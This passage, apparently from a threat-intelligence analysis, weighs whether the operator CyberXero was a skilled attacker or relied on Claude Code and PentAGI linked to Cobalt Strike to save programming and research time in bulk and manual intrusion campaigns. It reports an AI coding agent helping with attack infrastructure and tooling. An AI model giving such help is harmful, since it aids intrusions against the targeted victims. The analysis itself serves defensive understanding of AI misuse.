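CyberXero fits the time-saving view better. The operator kept a network of eight nodes running and attacked chosen targets by hand. Connecting PentAGI to Cobalt Strike also suggests some familiarity with how intrusions work. Claude Code probably helped mainly by saving the operator hours of programming and research, which would lower F in the bulk campaign and c in the manual one.

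The evidence for CyberXero's skill isn't conclusive, though. The Hacker News calls Cobalt Strike a commodity tool, and the bulk campaign relied on known flaws. Claude Code could have helped set up the servers. Leaving the working folder open was a beginner's mistake, although the WP-SHELLSTORM group made it too. SOCRadar traces CyberXero's activity back only to July 2026, so there is no earlier record of what the operator could do without AI. The session logs might help settle this, because a skilled operator would tend to give precise instructions and correct the agent's mistakes, while a novice would more often ask what to do next.
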